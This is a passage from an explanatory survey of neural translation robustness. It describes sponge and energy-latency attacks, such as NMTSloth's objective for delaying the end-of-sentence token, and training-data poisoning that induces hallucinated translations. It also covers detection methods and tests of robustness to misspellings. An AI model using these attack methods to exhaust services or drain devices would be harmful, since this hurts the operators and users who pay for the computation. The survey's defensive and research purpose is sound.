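The attacks had little effect on image classifiers. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, explains that the attacker can only make more of the network's internal values non-zero, so hardware that skips zeros saves less work. Shumailov and colleagues increased energy use by only 1% to 3% this way on a simulated chip. The effect on text classifiers was less predictable, since they also read a variable number of tokens. With inputs of length 50, sponge examples slowed a classifier by about 30% on two tasks but made it 20 times slower on a third. A text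 classifier's running time therefore isn't always fixed, even though it produces only one label.

The most extreme result came from Microsoft's Azure translation service, where a 50-character input raised the response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds and the outputs ran to thousands of characters. The service still reported confidence above 0.9 in these translations, so its confidence score did not indicate the failure.

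The factor of 6,000 is probably misleading, because its baseline of 1 millisecond is suspiciously fast for a full translation. On Shumailov and colleagues' own graphics card, the public translators needed 50 to 250 milliseconds for natural text. The researchers suspected that Azure was storing earlier results, which might explain the difference. Compared with 50 to 250 milliseconds, 6 seconds is a slowdown of 24 to 120 times, which is still serious for a service that charges by the length of the input.

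Later attackers have also tampered with the model itself. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes attacks that raise a network's energy use by poisoning its training data or changing its trained weights.

### Delaying the end of the sentence

Sponge examples are mostly gibberish. In *NMTSloth*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) looked for small edits to ordinary sentences that have the same effect. In one case, adding a "b" to a word in a German sentence increased translation time from 0.9 to 20.4 seconds.

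A translator stops when it writes the end-of-sentence marker or reaches a preset maximum length. The attack tries to delay the marker by minimising

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ(end) + pᵢ(oᵢ))

Here n is the length of the current translation, pᵢ(end) is the probability of the end marker at position i, and oᵢ is the token the model currently outputs there. The second term makes the current tokens less likely. Since each token depends on the earlier ones, changing the translation can also keep the model from stopping where it would have.

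The program uses the gradient of f to choose which source word to edit. For misspellings, it then tries inserting each letter or digit at each position in that word and keeps the version that produces the longest output. A six-letter word allows 434 such insertions if capitals count separately.

Chen and colleagues tested three public translators on 1,000 sentences each. The table shows how many times as long translation took on an ordinary processor after one edit:

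| Translator | Maximum length | Character inserted | Token replaced | Word replaced, same grammar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helsinki-NLP | 512 | 8.6 | 32.5 | 2.5 |
| T5 | 200 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AllenAI | 200 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The slowdowns vary widely. The paper's abstract gives 85% as the smallest, but two of the three attacks on AllenAI's translator slowed it by much less. Part of the difference between translators may come from the maximum output length, which was more than twice as long for Helsinki-NLP's model as for the others.

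Attacks on the content of a translation hardly affected its length. Seq2Sick, with one word changed, lengthened the outputs by 2% to 7%, and misspellings of the kind Belinkov and Bisk used lengthened them by 0.4% to 19%. A developer who tests only for wrong translations would therefore miss a weakness to attacks that lengthen the output.

A generator's failure can drain a phone's battery. Chen and colleagues ran T5 on a Samsung Galaxy S9+, where translating the same sentence 300 times used less than 1% of the battery. After they added a single opening bracket to the sentence, the 300 translations used 30%.

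*LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2022) extended the attack to nine models and showed that it works without the gradient. This black-box version deletes each source token in turn to find the one that affects the output length most, then edits that token. With one inserted character, it slowed T5 by a factor of 3.4, compared with 2.9 for the original. The gradient isn't essential because it only helps to choose the word, and both versions then try every insertion in that word. Of the nine models, those that complete sentences or write code also slowed down. But none of the nine was much larger than a gigabyte, so the figures may not apply to the far larger language models that now dominate translation.

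The simplest defence is a lower limit on output length. Of the 1,400 public translators whose limits Chen and colleagues could read, 98% allowed 500 to 600 tokens. They argue that a low limit is impractical because a limit of 42 would cut off half of the Russian translations in a collection of UN documents. However, the longest translation in the figures they print has a length of 180. A limit of 200 would have cut off none of the translations in those figures and would have reduced Helsinki-NLP's worst case by more than half.

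Shumailov and colleagues similarly suggest measuring how much computation normal inputs use and returning an error message when an input exceeds a threshold. This protects the service, but the user gets no translation, so an attacker who can edit someone else's text can still prevent it from being translated.

Chen and colleagues instead trained a small classifier to recognise the attacks from the encoder's output, before the decoder starts. It was right 87% to 100% of the time and added at most 1% to the computation needed for a normal translation. They trained and tested it on the same kinds of attack, so it might not catch one designed to evade it.

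## Why can one added word yield a translation unrelated to its source?

Some neural translation models could translate a sentence well but produce an unrelated translation when one common word was added in front of it. In an experiment with a small Transformer, this happened almost only to sentences the model had memorised during training. Such failures were rare in the large multilingual models researchers tested in 2023. Even for languages with little training data, on average at most about 3 in 1,000 altered sentences failed this way.

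Typing errors can also yield a translation unrelated to its source. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) trained an English-to-Chinese model that correctly translated a passage beginning "Republicans Abroad are not running a similar election". They then deleted one letter each from "Republicans", "are", "similar" and "of". The new Chinese output was a notice that administrators may keep or delete any comments on their site. A Chinese reader who knew no English could not tell from this output that the source was about an election.

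*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018; cited in later papers as Lee et al.) called such outputs hallucinations and found that many common designs of translation model were prone to them. A hallucination under perturbation is a collapse in translation quality after a small change to a source that the model had translated acceptably. This definition excludes sentences that the model couldn't translate even before the change.

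### How to detect a collapse

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted the 2018 detection procedure. Their version has three steps:

1. Translate the source, and continue only if the translation scores above 9 BLEU against the human reference.
2. Put one common word in front of the source and translate it again.
3. Record a hallucination if the new translation scores below 1 BLEU against the first one.

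They repeated steps 2 and 3 with 30 different words, drawn at random from the 100 most common in the training text. They added each word only at the start because the 2018 study had found this the most reliable way to provoke hallucinations.

The limit in step 3 is so strict that a translation scoring below it is probably the model's error. Adding "nicht" (not), for example, can change what a German sentence means, but a correct translation of the new sentence would still contain most of the words in the old translation, so it would normally score far above 1.

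The procedure can still mislabel outputs because it only counts shared words. It would flag text copied from the source instead of translated, and could flag a harmless rewording of a very short sentence. Xu and colleagues used a similar procedure but discarded outputs that closely resembled the source.

### Unrelated text and repeated text

Raunak and colleagues distinguish detached hallucinations, which are fluent but unrelated to the source, from oscillatory hallucinations, which repeat the same phrases.

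They produced both kinds on purpose by adding faulty sentence pairs to the training data of a German-to-English model. One of their test sentences, "das ist eine unerfreuliche situation , die wir künftig vermeiden wollen", says that this is an unpleasant situation and we want to avoid it in future. Models with different training data translated it as follows:

| Faulty pairs in the training data | Output |
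| --- | --- |
| None | "this is an unpleasant situation that we 're trying to avoid in the future" |
| A few English sentences, each paired with many unrelated German ones | "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this" |
| A few German sentences, each paired with many unrelated English ones | "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades, but the world …" |

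The last output then repeats "has been in the past".

To induce translations unrelated to their source, Raunak and colleagues paired each of 21 English sentences with 1,000 unrelated German ones. A model trained on these pairs could learn that the English sentences fit almost any source. For 8 of 21 German sentences it had not seen in training, the model output an exact copy of an English training sentence.

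To get the repetition, they paired each of those 21 German sentences with 1,000 unrelated English sentences. No single translation fits such a source, and the model produced repetitive text for 16 of the 21. The effects were weaker from English to German, with 2 exact copies and 10 repetitive outputs.

The faulty pairs made up about 12% of the training data but hardly affected BLEU on an ordinary test set. The German-to-English models trained on them scored 33.3 and 34.0, compared with 33.7 for the model trained without them, so BLEU alone would not have revealed the problem.

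Although these hallucinations occurred on unaltered sources, they suggest where the text of a detached hallucination can come from. The notice about comments in the Chinese example reads like website boilerplate, so the model may well have learned it from a web page paired with the wrong English text.

### Are memorised sentences the vulnerable ones?

Raunak and colleagues proposed that one added word can trigger an unrelated translation when the model has memorised the original sentence. They built on Vitaly Feldman's long-tail theory, which says that a model may need to memorise rare examples to perform well, because what it learns from common examples doesn't cover them. If the model has memorised a translation, it may depend on recognising the source as a whole, and an added word could prevent that. Faulty training data doesn't explain why a single added word would have this effect.

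To test this, they first had to measure memorisation. They trained ten small Transformers to translate from German to English, each on a random 101,000 of the 160,000 sentence pairs in a collection of TED talks in both languages. Any given pair was therefore missing from between three and four of the ten training sets on average. The memorisation value of pair i is

mem(i) = (average score on i of the models that trained on it) − (average score on i of the models that did not)

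The score uses chrF, on a scale from 0 to 1, to compare a model's translation of the source with the human translation. If the models that were trained on a sentence average 0.95 on it and the others average 0.25, its memorisation value is the difference, 0.70.

One of the highest values, 0.94, belongs to "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", which is translated as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". A model is unlikely to produce "gobble" unless it has trained on this pair. A sentence about people having "das gleiche gehirn" (the same brain) has a value of 0, because the models translated it equally well whether or not they had trained on it.

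Raunak and colleagues then took the 100 sentences with the highest values and 100 random others, and added each of the 30 common words to each sentence. They repeated the comparison with two other ways of scoring memorisation. The table shows how many sentences hallucinated at least once, and in brackets how many of the 3,000 altered sentences did so:

| Score used to measure memorisation | Memorised sentences | Random sentences |
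| --- | --- | --- |
| chrF | 51 (431) | 1 (1) |
| BLEU | 42 (180) | 2 (2) |
| Exact match with the reference | 8 (30) | 4 (5) |

The gap between 51 and 1 is far too large to be chance. The gap between 8 and 4 could easily be chance, but exact matching is a crude measure of memorisation because it gives a nearly perfect translation the same score as a useless one. Even in the 51 vulnerable sentences, only about 8 of the 30 added words caused a collapse on average.

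Part of the gap may have other explanations. The memorised sentences have an unusual form, which could itself make translation unstable. Besides the one about gobbling, the published examples include a calculation of powers of two and a dialogue that alternates between "beweg dich" (move) and "nein" (no). A few flagged outputs may also be harmless, since changing "gobble" to "munch" throughout would remove almost all the overlap.

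The test also used only training sentences, while most users translate new ones. Memorisation can't directly explain a collapse on a sentence the model has never seen, though that sentence may resemble one in the training data. The test is strong evidence that memorised sentences are fragile in this small model, but it doesn't show that memorisation causes every such failure.

### What the attention weights show

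Raunak and colleagues also compared how the model distributed its attention over memorised and random sentences. They used entropy, which measures how widely the weights are spread:

H = −Σᵢ aᵢ log aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the weight on source token i. H is zero if one token has all the weight, and log n if n tokens share it equally. In the last layer of the decoder, H averaged 1.85 for memorised sentences and 2.70 for random ones. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to attention shared equally among about 6 and 15 tokens. The last source token, which carries little information about the content, also had more weight in the memorised sentences (0.35 compared with 0.25).

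Earlier researchers had seen similarly narrow attention in hallucinated translations, so the result further links memorisation to hallucination. However, it doesn't show that narrow attention causes the collapse. About half of the memorised sentences never produced hallucinations, and the averages include them. Sentence length may also contribute, because attention over a short source is spread across fewer tokens, which lowers its maximum entropy.

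### Does the model stop using the source?

Xu and colleagues found that a hallucinating model still uses the source rather than simply continuing its own output. They trained a Transformer on 18 million English-Chinese sentence pairs and altered 50,000 of its training sentences in three ways. Misspelling words produced 623 hallucinations, capitalizing the first letter of random words produced 270, and inserting a token at the start of the sentence produced 1,307. They then compared each hallucination with the good translation of the original sentence.

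For this they used layerwise relevance propagation, which traces each output word back through the network. It starts with the model's score for the word and divides it among the internal values of one layer after another, keeping the total constant. Every source token and every word already written ends up with a share, and the shares add up to 1.

The source's total share was slightly higher in the hallucinations, by about 0.1. Unlike in the other translations, a few source tokens received most of that share, especially those at the beginning of the sentence, even when the misspellings were elsewhere.

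The shares also stayed almost the same from one output word to the next. In a good translation they change, because different output words depend on different parts of the source. Xu and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of shares are proportional. An invented source with four tokens illustrates the difference:

| | Shares for one output word | Shares for the next | Cosine similarity |
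| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good translation | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.31 |
| Hallucination | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.98 |

In the real data, hallucinations had a higher average similarity than good translations, by about 3.2 standard deviations when the output was repetitive and 2.2 when it was not.

Attention weights were less reliable. For the more fluent hallucinations, they changed more between steps than in good translations, the opposite of what layerwise relevance propagation showed. The model also did not rely more on the end-of-source marker when hallucinating. The marker's share was 10.8% in hallucinations and 11.2% in good translations. This is another reason to be cautious about the attention statistics of Raunak and colleagues.

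The same patterns appear when the source is unaltered. Xu and colleagues trained a tiny classifier on hallucinations they had provoked, then tested it on translations of unaltered text. Given one hallucination and one other translation, it gave the hallucination the higher hallucination score about 91% of the time for German-to-English translation and 96% for English-to-Chinese.

Xu and colleagues had deliberately collected test data rich in hallucinations, though, and in their tests the probability that the model gives to its own output was no better than guessing. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) warn that earlier detection methods fall short on hallucinations that nobody has provoked, and report that even the model's probability is more informative than those methods on such data.

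### Why the output doesn't recover

Relevance shares describe the failure but do not explain why the model fails to return to the source after a bad start. Exposure bias may be part of the reason. In standard training, the decoder always receives the correct earlier words, but during translation it receives the words it has generated. After an error, it must therefore continue from a kind of input that did not occur in training.

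In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Wang and Sennrich found that exposure bias partly caused hallucinations on unfamiliar subject matter. Minimum risk training, which avoids this bias, reduced them. They did not study added words, but their explanation could apply there too and is compatible with memorisation. An added word might stop the model from recognising a memorised sentence, and exposure bias might then keep it from recovering after the first wrong words.

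### Larger multilingual models

The models in these experiments translated a single language pair. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues tested five multilingual models. Three belong to the M2M-100 family, which covers 100 languages and was trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs. The fourth, SMaLL100, is a small model that learned from the outputs of the largest M2M-100 model. The fifth was the March 2023 GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT.

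They translated Wikipedia sentences from English into 31 languages, with and without misspellings, wrong capitals or an added first word. For each language, they considered only sentences that all five models translated acceptably (above 9 on a version of BLEU that counts subword tokens), and kept the fifth with the best average score. A model hallucinated if its score for the disturbed version fell below 3. These are the average rates in their preprint, grouped by how much training data exists for each language:

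| Model | Parameters | Low-resource (7 languages) | Mid-resource (19) | High-resource (5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M2M-100, small | 418 million | 0.261% | 0.140% | 0% |
| M2M-100, medium | 1.2 billion | 0.083% | 0.035% | 0% |
| M2M-100, large | 12 billion | 0.296% | 0.017% | 0% |
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 0.213% | 0.009% | 0.017% |
| ChatGPT | – | 0.059% | 0.183% | 0% |

In low-resource languages, the largest M2M-100 model hallucinated more often than the medium one and slightly more often than the smallest, which has about a thirtieth as many parameters. But these averages are based on very few hallucinations. SMaLL100's rate for high-resource languages comes from a single language, whose rate must have been about 0.085%, or 1 in 1,200. The table's other averages all fit a test of about 1,200 disturbed sentences per language. If that is right, the smallest, medium and largest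 M2M-100 models hallucinated about 22, 7 and 25 times in the low-resource languages, SMaLL100 about 18 times and ChatGPT about 5.

Nearly all of the largest model's 25 failures also came from three of the seven low-resource languages. It produced about one failure in a fourth language and none in the rest. Guerreiro and colleagues single out Asturian, where the largest model and SMaLL100 hallucinated significantly more often than the smallest M2M-100 model. Because the failures were so concentrated, the results don't establish that the largest model is more fragile in general, but they do show that making a model 30 times larger did not eliminate these failures.

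In mid-resource languages, failures fell with each increase in model size, from about 32 to 8 and then 4. Larger models may therefore help once a language has enough training data. The quality of the original translation correlated only very weakly with hallucination, so translating the original sentence well gave little protection.

Testing only the best-translated sentences also makes the rates look reassuring. In a separate test of unaltered text without that selection, Guerreiro and colleagues found far more hallucinations. In low-resource languages paired with English, the three M2M-100 models hallucinated on 15.2%, 12.5% and 11.2% of sentences, from smallest to largest. The two tests used different languages and criteria, so we can't compare the rates exactly. But for people using these models in low-resource languages, ordinary sentences that the model couldn't translate were probably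 a much bigger risk than typing errors in sentences it could.

SMaLL100 hallucinated on only 2.4% of the unaltered sentences. Its decoder has 3 layers, compared with 12 in the larger models, and Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that a weaker decoder has to rely more on the encoder's representation of the source. SMaLL100 was also trained on equal amounts of data for every language pair, so either difference could explain the low rate. Its translations were not necessarily better overall.

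### ChatGPT's different failures

ChatGPT had the lowest rate of the five models in low-resource languages but the highest in mid-resource ones. When it failed, it wrote in the wrong language, added text, or did not translate at all. In one case it replied that the source was an English sentence, "so there is no way to translate it to Vietnamese". It never got stuck repeating characters, unlike conventional translation models, which often did.

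Most of these failures disappeared when Guerreiro and colleagues asked for another translation of the same altered sentence. They ran ChatGPT with its default settings, which choose words partly at random, while the other models used beam search. Some of ChatGPT's failures may therefore have come from this randomness rather than from the misspelling or added word. To check, a tester would have to translate the original sentence several times as well and count the failures.

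### Language models since 2025

More recent studies of language models have mostly looked for hallucinations in translations of unaltered text. They show how often models hallucinate on such text, but not how adding a word would affect the translation.

The failure is also rare in large language models. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) translated 500,000 English news sentences with ALMA-7B-R, a language model specialised for translation. An automatic detector flagged 0.01% of the translations into German and 0.46% of those into Chinese. Native speakers confirmed that most of the flagged translations contained severe errors.

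Quotation marks, web addresses and phrases in capitals made hallucinations more likely. Like the changes in the perturbation tests, these are minor features of the text, so the model still seems somewhat sensitive to the form of the source. The sentences that failed also varied by target language, which suggests that no source sentence is inherently untranslatable for the model.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, report that leading language models hallucinate on almost none of the sentences in older test collections. To find harder cases, they had four commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, translate 4 million English sentences into 11 languages. Linguists confirmed 5,435 hallucinations among the 16 million translations, or about 1 in 3,000. The true rate may be higher, because the linguists checked only translations that at least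 two of three other language models had flagged.

Their definition of hallucination includes output in the wrong language and invented details, as well as translations that lose the whole source. One Chinese translation, for example, added that somebody had bought a television box on the shopping site Tmall. Most hallucinations by GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were in the wrong language, while most of Qwen3-Max's were additions.

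When Wu and colleagues gave the source sentences from these 5,435 cases to 17 language models, the best hallucinated on about 33% and the worst on 84%. These figures are a poor guide to error rates in everyday use, since each sentence was included because a model had already failed on it. But they show that different models often fail on the same sentences. *TransClean* (2026) examines two related faults, added explanations and output in the wrong language, in 12 language models and 22 language pairs.

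A language model's output can also depart from the source because the model never starts translating. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) shows this in Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model that sometimes replied to the source as if it were a message, elaborated on its topic or continued it. In the published examples, amplifying a single feature of the model's internal activity made it translate the same sentences correctly, so it must already have been able to translate them.

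## Are large pretrained translators more robust to misspellings than older ones?

Large pretrained translators withstand misspellings much better than older models. If one English word in ten contains two swapped letters, a conventional English-to-French model loses about 7 COMET points, while GPT-3.5 loses less than half a point. On clean text, the two models are only about 1 point apart. The cause of the difference is still unclear, because neither model size nor the number of languages covered is enough to explain it.

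These figures come from *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, which Ben Peters and André Martins posted in 2024 and presented at the ACL conference in July 2025. They asked whether translators still need special training or designs to cope with misspelled text. None of the openly available models they tested used any technique designed for that purpose.

### Four translators and four typing errors

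Peters and Martins compared four kinds of translator:

- OPUS-MT models, called OPUS below, are Transformers that learn a single language pair from scratch. They have between 74 and 235 million parameters.
- NLLB (No Language Left Behind) also has an encoder and a decoder and learns from translated text, but one model covers 202 languages. The main tests used the version with 3.3 billion parameters.
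- TowerInstruct, or Tower, is a decoder-only language model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers started from Meta's Llama 2 and trained it further to follow translation instructions in 10 languages.
- GPT-3.5 is a commercial language model from OpenAI, which has not disclosed its size or training data.

The test sentences came from FLORES-200, a collection with human translations in about 200 languages. Peters and Martins translated them between English and German, French, Korean and Portuguese, in both directions. Before translation, a program made a typing error in a set share of the words, from 10% to 100%. It swapped two neighbouring letters, dropped a letter, doubled a letter, or replaced a letter with one next to it on the language's usual keyboard. Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, so the program first split the blocks into the letters a person would type.

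Peters and Martins gave COMET the clean source even when the translator had received the misspelled one. Otherwise, COMET's own sensitivity to misspellings could have affected the scores.

### COMET-slope

Each translator has a series of scores, one for every noise level. To reduce the series to one number, Peters and Martins fitted a straight line to the change in score. If p is the share of words with an error and d is the change in COMET compared with clean text, the line is

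d ≈ βp

and the COMET-slope is β. The line has to pass through the origin, because the change is zero by definition when there are no errors. Least squares then gives

β = Σ pᵢdᵢ / Σ pᵢ²

where the sums run over the noise levels. We can read β as the predicted change in COMET if every word contained an error, so a slope closer to zero means a more robust model. Multiplying β by 0.1 gives the prediction for a text with errors in 10% of its words.

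This prediction can be inaccurate at low noise levels, because the formula gives much more weight to heavily damaged text. If a hypothetical model loses 3 points at 10% noise, 14 at 50% and 20 at 100%, the slope is −(0.1 × 3 + 0.5 × 14 + 1 × 20) / (0.01 + 0.25 + 1) ≈ −21.7. This predicts a loss of 2.2 points at 10% noise instead of 3. Real text rarely has errors in more than a few percent of its words, so the slope is better for comparing models than for predicting exact losses.

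These are the results for swapped letters from English to French:

| Model | COMET on clean text | COMET-slope | Predicted loss at 10% noise | Predicted score at 10% noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPUS | 87.74 | −71.02 | 7.1 | 80.6 |
| NLLB | 88.11 | −21.81 | 2.2 | 85.9 |
| Tower | 88.79 | −18.70 | 1.9 | 86.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.83 | −4.46 | 0.4 | 88.4 |

The four models are within 1.1 points of each other on clean text but almost 8 points apart at 10% noise. As a rule of thumb, Nishimwe and colleagues treat a COMET difference as meaningful only if it is larger than 0.5 points, and by that standard GPT-3.5's predicted loss is too small to matter. Even with an error in every word, GPT-3.5 would lose about 4.5 points, which is less than OPUS loses with an error in one word in ten.

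Overall translation quality can't explain these differences. From French to English, OPUS and NLLB score almost the same on clean text (89.21 and 89.25), but their slopes for swapped letters are −66.00 and −20.75. Someone who compared the two on an ordinary test set would have no reason to expect this gap.

### Which errors do the most harm?

The ranking is similar for the other errors. This table averages the slopes over all eight translation directions:

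| Error | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | −67.2 | −20.9 | −23.1 | −6.8 |
| Letter dropped | −59.7 | −19.5 | −19.1 | −8.0 |
| Letter doubled | −45.4 | −4.0 | −4.1 | −1.8 |
| Neighbouring key | −66.9 | −23.9 | −28.7 | −9.7 |

Doubled letters hardly affected the larger models. Doubling a letter changes a word less than the other errors do, since every original letter stays in order, and people often stretch words this way online. OPUS still lost more from doubled letters than the other models did from any kind of error.

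GPT-3.5 was the most robust model in 31 of the 32 combinations of error type and translation direction. The exception was doubled letters from Korean to English, where NLLB did slightly better. GPT-3.5 was unusually weak in that direction, with a slope of −20.9 for swapped letters, compared with −3.8 to −6.8 in the other seven directions.

Tower was more robust to swapped or dropped letters when the source was English, and NLLB was more robust when it was another language. This may be because Llama 2, on which Tower is based, was trained mostly on English text, which would have contained many more English misspellings than German or Korean ones. However, NLLB was more robust to keyboard errors even when the source was English, so this can't be the whole explanation.

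### Fluent but wrong

Peters and Martins also checked whether the translations still read like normal English by measuring their perplexity under GPT-2. Perplexity is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Fluent text usually has a lower perplexity than garbled text.

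NLLB's and GPT-3.5's English stayed fluent as more letters were swapped in the French source. This is unsurprising for GPT-3.5, whose translations stayed good. But NLLB's slope in this direction was about −21, so its accuracy fell considerably even though its English still read well. (The caption of the paper's graph gives the direction as English to French, but the main text gives it as French to English, which makes more sense because GPT-2 was trained almost entirely on English.)

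For an invented example, suppose a model translates "Le médecni arrive lundi", a misspelling of "Le médecin arrive lundi" (the doctor arrives on Monday), as "The medicine arrives on Monday". GPT-2 would score this sentence as fluent, and a reader who hadn't seen the French wouldn't notice the error. A stronger model therefore makes fewer errors than one that copies misspelled words, but its errors can be harder to notice.

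### Neither size nor multilingual training is enough

Even the largest version of OPUS has only about a fourteenth as many parameters as NLLB, and OPUS is the only one of the models limited to a single language pair. Peters and Martins therefore repeated the English-to-French test with swapped letters on three more multilingual models: two smaller versions of NLLB and the 1.2-billion-parameter version of M2M-100.

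| Model | Parameters | Effect of swapped letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | Moderate loss |
| NLLB | 1.3 billion | Similar to the 3.3-billion version |
| NLLB | 600 million | Between the larger NLLB models and OPUS |
| M2M-100 | 1.2 billion | Nearly as bad as OPUS |
| OPUS | 233 million | Severe loss |

The most informative comparison is between NLLB and M2M-100 at 1.2 to 1.3 billion parameters. Both models are multilingual and almost the same size, but NLLB is robust to misspellings and M2M-100 is fragile. Even the 600-million-parameter NLLB model did better than the M2M-100 model with twice as many parameters. Neither size nor multilingual training is therefore enough to make a model robust.

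The OPUS models are further evidence that size alone does little for robustness. The English-to-French model has about three times as many parameters as the English-to-German one, but their slopes for swapped letters are similar, at −71.0 and −73.6. Into English, the larger French model has a slope of −66.0 and the smaller German model −65.8. The languages differ, so this isn't a controlled test, but a large benefit from tripling the size would probably be visible.

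Within the NLLB family, size seems to help up to a point, since the 600-million-parameter model did worse than the other two. However, its training also differed, because it learned from the outputs of a 54-billion-parameter version of NLLB.

A large amount of training data isn't enough either, since M2M-100 was trained on billions of sentence pairs. The kind of data may matter more, such as how much informal text remained after filtering. Peters and Martins did not test this and left the cause open. A proper test would involve training models of several sizes on the same data, then varying the data while keeping model size fixed.

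The M2M-100 result also limits what can be concluded from the low hallucination rates that Guerreiro and colleagues found for the same model. They counted only near-total collapses in translation quality, so a model can have a low hallucination rate and still lose a large share of its quality when many words are misspelled.

GPT-3.5 is even harder to explain because so little is known about it, which Peters and Martins say makes it difficult to draw scientific conclusions from its results. They cite earlier work in which the related GPT-4 restored scrambled words almost perfectly. A model that can do this may in effect correct the source before translating it, though nobody has shown that GPT-3.5 works this way.

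### Does token splitting explain the difference?

Peters and Martins measured the average number of tokens per word in clean text and in text with keyboard errors. The last column of this table adds the slopes for the same errors from English to French:

| Model | Tokens per English word, clean | With keyboard errors | COMET-slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPUS | 1.25 | 2.71 | −73.35 |
| NLLB | 1.40 | 2.20 | −25.07 |
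| Tower | 1.42 | 2.47 | −27.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.24 | 2.23 | −8.17 |

OPUS had both the largest increase in tokens and the steepest drop in quality. But GPT-3.5 lost only a third as much quality as NLLB, even though its token count rose more (80% versus 57%). Token splitting may contribute to OPUS's problems, but it can't explain the difference between the other models.

The Korean results also suggest that token overlap does not determine robustness. Tower splits even clean Korean almost letter by letter, into more than six tokens per word, so a typing error changes only a few of its tokens. Peters and Martins measured the overlap between the tokens of the clean text and those of a version with an error in every word, where 100 means no change. With doubled letters, the overlap was 75 for Tower, 66 for GPT-3.5, 46 for NLLB and 37 for OPUS. Yet when translating from Korean to English with these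 errors, Tower lost almost twice as much quality as NLLB, with slopes of −7.66 and −4.19. Tower also did worse than NLLB with swapped and dropped letters, and only slightly better with keyboard errors.

This fits Altıntaş and colleagues' earlier finding that a model reading raw bytes was only slightly more resistant to noise than models with ordinary tokenizers. How a model has learned to handle unusual tokens probably matters more than how many it receives.

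Keyboard errors split words into more tokens, which makes an English text more than twice as long for OPUS and almost twice as long for GPT-3.5. Many commercial services charge by the token, so misspelled text can cost more to translate even when the translation is right.

### Reddit comments

Peters and Martins also tested the models on natural noise, using MTNT, Michel and Neubig's collection of Reddit comments. The COMET scores were:

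| Model | English to French | French to English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPUS | 77.51 | 80.07 |
| OPUS, further trained on MTNT | 79.37 | 81.67 |
| NLLB | 79.20 | 80.70 |
| NLLB, further trained on MTNT | 80.85 | 82.60 |
| Tower | 80.65 | 82.80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.33 | 84.72 |

In English-to-French translation, GPT-3.5 led OPUS by 1.1 points on clean FLORES sentences but by 3.8 points on the Reddit comments. From French to English, its lead grew from 0.2 to 4.7 points.

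Misspellings can account for only part of this. If the 2.18 spelling errors per 100 words in the English comments were as harmful as swapped letters, OPUS would lose about 1.5 points and GPT-3.5 about 0.1, which would explain roughly half of the 2.7 points by which GPT-3.5's lead grew. The rest probably reflects slang, unusual subjects and loose grammar, which occur more often in larger models' training data. *PheMT* (2020), a paper on another collection of user-written text, notes that the MTNT comments also vary in politeness and subject.

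A little more training on Reddit comments improved OPUS and NLLB by between 1.6 and 1.9 points. NLLB then matched Tower, which had no such training, but both OPUS and NLLB still scored below GPT-3.5. Peters and Martins also ran the comments through spelling correctors before translation, which lowered the scores of all four models.

### Tweets with corrected versions

Because MTNT has no corrected version, Peters and Martins also tested the models on MultiLexNorm, a collection of social media posts, mostly tweets, with corrections made by hand. They used 1,967 English sentences, 583 German ones and 531 Spanish ones, in which 7% to 9% of the words were non-standard. The models translated the English sentences into German and Spanish, and the German and Spanish sentences into English.

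MultiLexNorm was made for research on spelling correction, so it has no reference translations. Peters and Martins used three measures that don't need any. Let x_c be the corrected version of a tweet (for example, "see you tomorrow" for "c u tmrw"), y_c the translation of x_c, and y_n the translation of the original tweet.

- Faux-BLEU is the BLEU score of y_n with y_c as the reference. It is high if the two translations use the same words.
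- Faux-COMET does the same with COMET, so it gives some credit for different words with the same meaning.
- ΔQE uses COMETKiwi, a relative of COMET that rates a translation from the source alone. It is the difference QE(x_c, y_c) − QE(x_c, y_n), or how much worse the tweet's translation is as a translation of the corrected sentence.

The first two are versions of the consistency measure of Niu and colleagues, so they too penalise different but equally good wording. From German to English, OPUS had a slightly higher faux-BLEU than Tower (75.4 compared with 74.6), although its loss of quality by ΔQE was almost twice as large. ΔQE is therefore the better measure of damage. Lower values are better:

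| Model | English to German | German to English | English to Spanish | Spanish to English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPUS | 6.54 | 4.04 | 4.51 | 2.80 |
| NLLB | 2.73 | 2.70 | 2.16 | 2.39 |
| Tower | 1.74 | 2.18 | 1.50 | 1.98 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.15 | 1.32 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The models rank in the same order in every translation direction, so the larger models' advantage extends to errors that people make. But the advantage is smaller than it was for swapped letters. From English to German, OPUS lost 19 times as much as GPT-3.5 with swapped letters and 6 times as much with human errors. From German to English, the ratio fell from 15 to 3.

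One likely reason is that tweets contain abbreviations and slang, which a model can't decode just by rearranging letters. The metric may also slightly underrate GPT-3.5. If the model translated a casual tweet into casual German, COMETKiwi might score the result lower because the corrected source is in standard English.

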